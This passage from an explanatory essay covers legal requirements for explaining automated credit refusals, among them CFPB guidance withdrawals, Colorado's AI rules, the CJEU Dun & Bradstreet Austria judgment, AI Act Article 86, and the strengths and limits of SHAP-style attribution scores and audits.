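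On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency said it now issues guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting its enforcement to what the law requires, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker* in April 2026.

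The withdrawal notice says that many of the documents misread the law, and it criticises one by name, an opinion on fees for account information. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, is therefore not quite right to say that the notice doesn't question their content. But the notice makes no specific criticism of the two circulars on credit notices. The duty they explained comes from the Act and Regulation B, and most of what they said about reasons also appears in the official interpretation, which the CFPB has not withdrawn. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons is still breaking the law, though the CFPB is less likely to pursue it.

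In April 2026, the CFPB also published a rule amending Regulation B. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026. The other main changes concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons in a notice, and the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among the topics covered.

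The new rule affects what scores could prove in a discrimination case. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, in the National Law Review, quotes a new comment under which neutral criteria are unlawful only if they serve as proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group. QII can show that a feature produces a gap between groups, but attribution methods cannot show why the lender included that feature.

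Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks will also have to show a refused customer all the data the AI used and give her a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help a customer find a wrong entry, but not judge how much it mattered. A list of scores could help her decide which entries to check first.

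### The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law requires more than the names of features. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The main judgment interpreting this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a phone contract costing €10 a month.

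A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. When she asked how the company had calculated her score, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The company provided nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision decided that it had complied. CK challenged this, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

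They had also appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she got for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert wanted the company to add a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. For a scorecard, these items would let her recalculate her score and see how a different address or age would have changed it. A model that sums the outputs of hundreds of trees has no comparable list of values and ranges.

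The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This standard differs from the expert's formula. An algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, neither is a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

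CK would learn much more from a list of SHAP values than from "equal weighting". The list would show which data lowered her score and by how much, if the company also explained whom it had compared her with. It wouldn't directly answer the question about different data. The refused applicant in the seven-feature example is 110 points short. Raising any one feature to the average for all applicants would add at most 55 points, and she would need to improve at least three to pass. She could work this out from her SHAP values and the cutoff because that model only adds up points. With most other models, the lender would have to run the model on changed data and report the results.

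Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more. The Court of Justice held that a company that argues this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria can't keep a rule that normally denies access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the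 decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 clearly covers a loan officer who decides with the help of a score. A list of attributions might supply some of the main elements of her decision, but it can't describe the system's role. To understand that role, the applicant would also need to know whether the officer could overrule the score, whether she looked at anything else, and what she did when other information conflicted with the score.

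Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no effect until the duties for those systems apply. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR if her case falls under it.

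### The case for scores and the case against

The best argument for scores in credit notices is that they are specific to the person and others can check them. If a lender keeps the model, the application, the reference cases and the random seed, an auditor can calculate the same numbers years later. She can't do this with a loan officer's recollection of why an application seemed weak. Scores can also help an organisation examine its model before refusing anyone.

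The Bank of England, which supervises British banks, published *Machine learning explainability in finance* (2019), in which Philippe Bracke and Carsten Jung worked with Datta and Sen, two of the researchers behind QII, to apply the method to a model of mortgage defaults. They found that the size of the loan relative to the property's value and the current interest rate were important, in line with earlier economic research. The explanations varied considerably between groups of loans, so they reported results for clusters of similar explanations, as Merrick and Taly also recommend. They warned that considerable uncertainty about the model remained. The paper shows that a supervisor's staff could apply QII to real financial data, but it didn't test notices to borrowers, and staff research isn't official policy.

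Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and are useful to an applicant only under assumptions that often fail. Two of these are that she can make the changes and that the lender can put different features on a common scale from its data alone. In the seven-feature example, recent applications and income lower her score by about the same number of points, but waiting six months is much easier than changing career.

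They also question the assumption that a feature matters only for the loan decision. A second job might improve her score but leave her no time to care for her children. The explanation is also reliable guidance only if the model stays the same. If the lender retrains it before she applies again, the feature she spent a year improving may no longer count.

These objections apply to any short list of reasons, whether or not the lender used SHAP to choose it. They are stronger against using notices as advice than against using them to find mistakes, because a person can dispute a missed payment that never happened even if the model later changes. SHAP's precise numbers could make a list look more authoritative than it is.

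Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out that a lender that can't disclose everything has the power to choose what to disclose. In the seven-feature example, the lender could pick the list least likely to provoke a complaint and still follow an approved method. Whoever controls the model or the reference data can also make the scores themselves misleading.

### What an independent check needs

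An auditor who receives only the final scores can confirm that they add up, but not that they describe the model used to refuse the applicant. She needs to be able to run that exact version of the model on the application as the model received it. She also needs the reference cases, the rules for grouping features and turning them into text, and a record of any policy rules or human decisions that came before or after the model. If she chooses which applications to examine, the lender can't limit her to cases that make the lender look good.

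An auditor who recalculates the lender's scores by the lender's own method will repeat any bias in that method, so she should try other reasonable reference groups and run the model on changed applications. The third list in the example compares the applicant with people just above the cutoff and keeps the two balances separate. If the auditor raised all four named features to that group's averages, the applicant's score would reach only 448, which is 12 points below the cutoff. An applicant could therefore fix everything the notice mentions and be refused again, even though the notice may be lawful.

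Few outsiders have this kind of access. The CFPB notes that other federal agencies and the states can enforce many of the same laws, and in the EU an authority or court can examine a model that a company wants to keep secret. Researchers who have only public data will find it harder to compare the reasons lenders give, because in May 2026 the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.
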